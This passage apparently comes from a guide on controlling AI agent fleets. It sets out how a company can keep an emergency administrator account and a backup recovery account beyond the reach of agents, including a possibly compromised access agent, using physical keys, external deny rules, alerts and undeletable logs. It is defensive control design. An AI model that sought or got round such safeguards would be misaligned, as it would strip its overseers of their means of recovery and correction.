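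Companies can prepare for this with an emergency account, a login with broad rights that people use only when the normal route fails. It would be an attractive target for an attacker who controls an agent, so the company needs to keep it out of the fleet's reach:

- People hold its credentials on physical security keys, and no copy exists anywhere an agent's program can read.
- It doesn't depend on the sign-in system that the access agent manages.
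- A denial set from outside the access agent's control prevents every agent from changing the account's credentials or permissions.
- Any use of it immediately alerts several people, and the record goes to a place where the account can't delete it.
- People test it regularly, because a login that nobody has used for two years may no longer work.

AWS supports a similar separation for backups. If an attacker compromises a company's main account, the company can set up a clean recovery account and have an approval team share the backups with it (AWS, 2025). If the access agent's rights are limited to the main account, neither the agent nor anyone who takes it over can use those rights to change who may enter the recovery account.
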